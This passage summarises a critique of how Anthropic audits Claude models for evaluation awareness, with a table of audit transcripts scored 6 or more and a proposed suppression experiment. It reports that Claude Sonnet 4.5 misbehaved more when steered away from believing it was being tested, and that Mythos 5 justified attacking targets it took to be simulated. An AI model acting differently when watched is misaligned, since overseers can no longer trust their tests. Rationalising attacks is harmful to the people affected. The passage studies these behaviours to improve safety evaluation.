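Anthropic already used internal readouts regularly in its assessments. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company examined audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to the models in the July assessment. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model.

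| Model | Share of audit transcripts scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Both directions are possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers steered it away from the idea that it was being tested, so that awareness had made it look safer than it was. Mythos 5 used the idea that its targets were simulated to justify attacking them, so in that case a belief about the test made its behaviour worse. A share of 43% could therefore mean that the audits underestimate the risk, or that they overestimate it.

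Anthropic could repeat the same audits while suppressing the models' awareness of being tested, and again while suppressing unrelated concepts as a control. This would help to show whether that awareness reduces misbehaviour. If misbehaviour rose only when the awareness was suppressed, Anthropic could estimate how much safer its models look in tests than they are.
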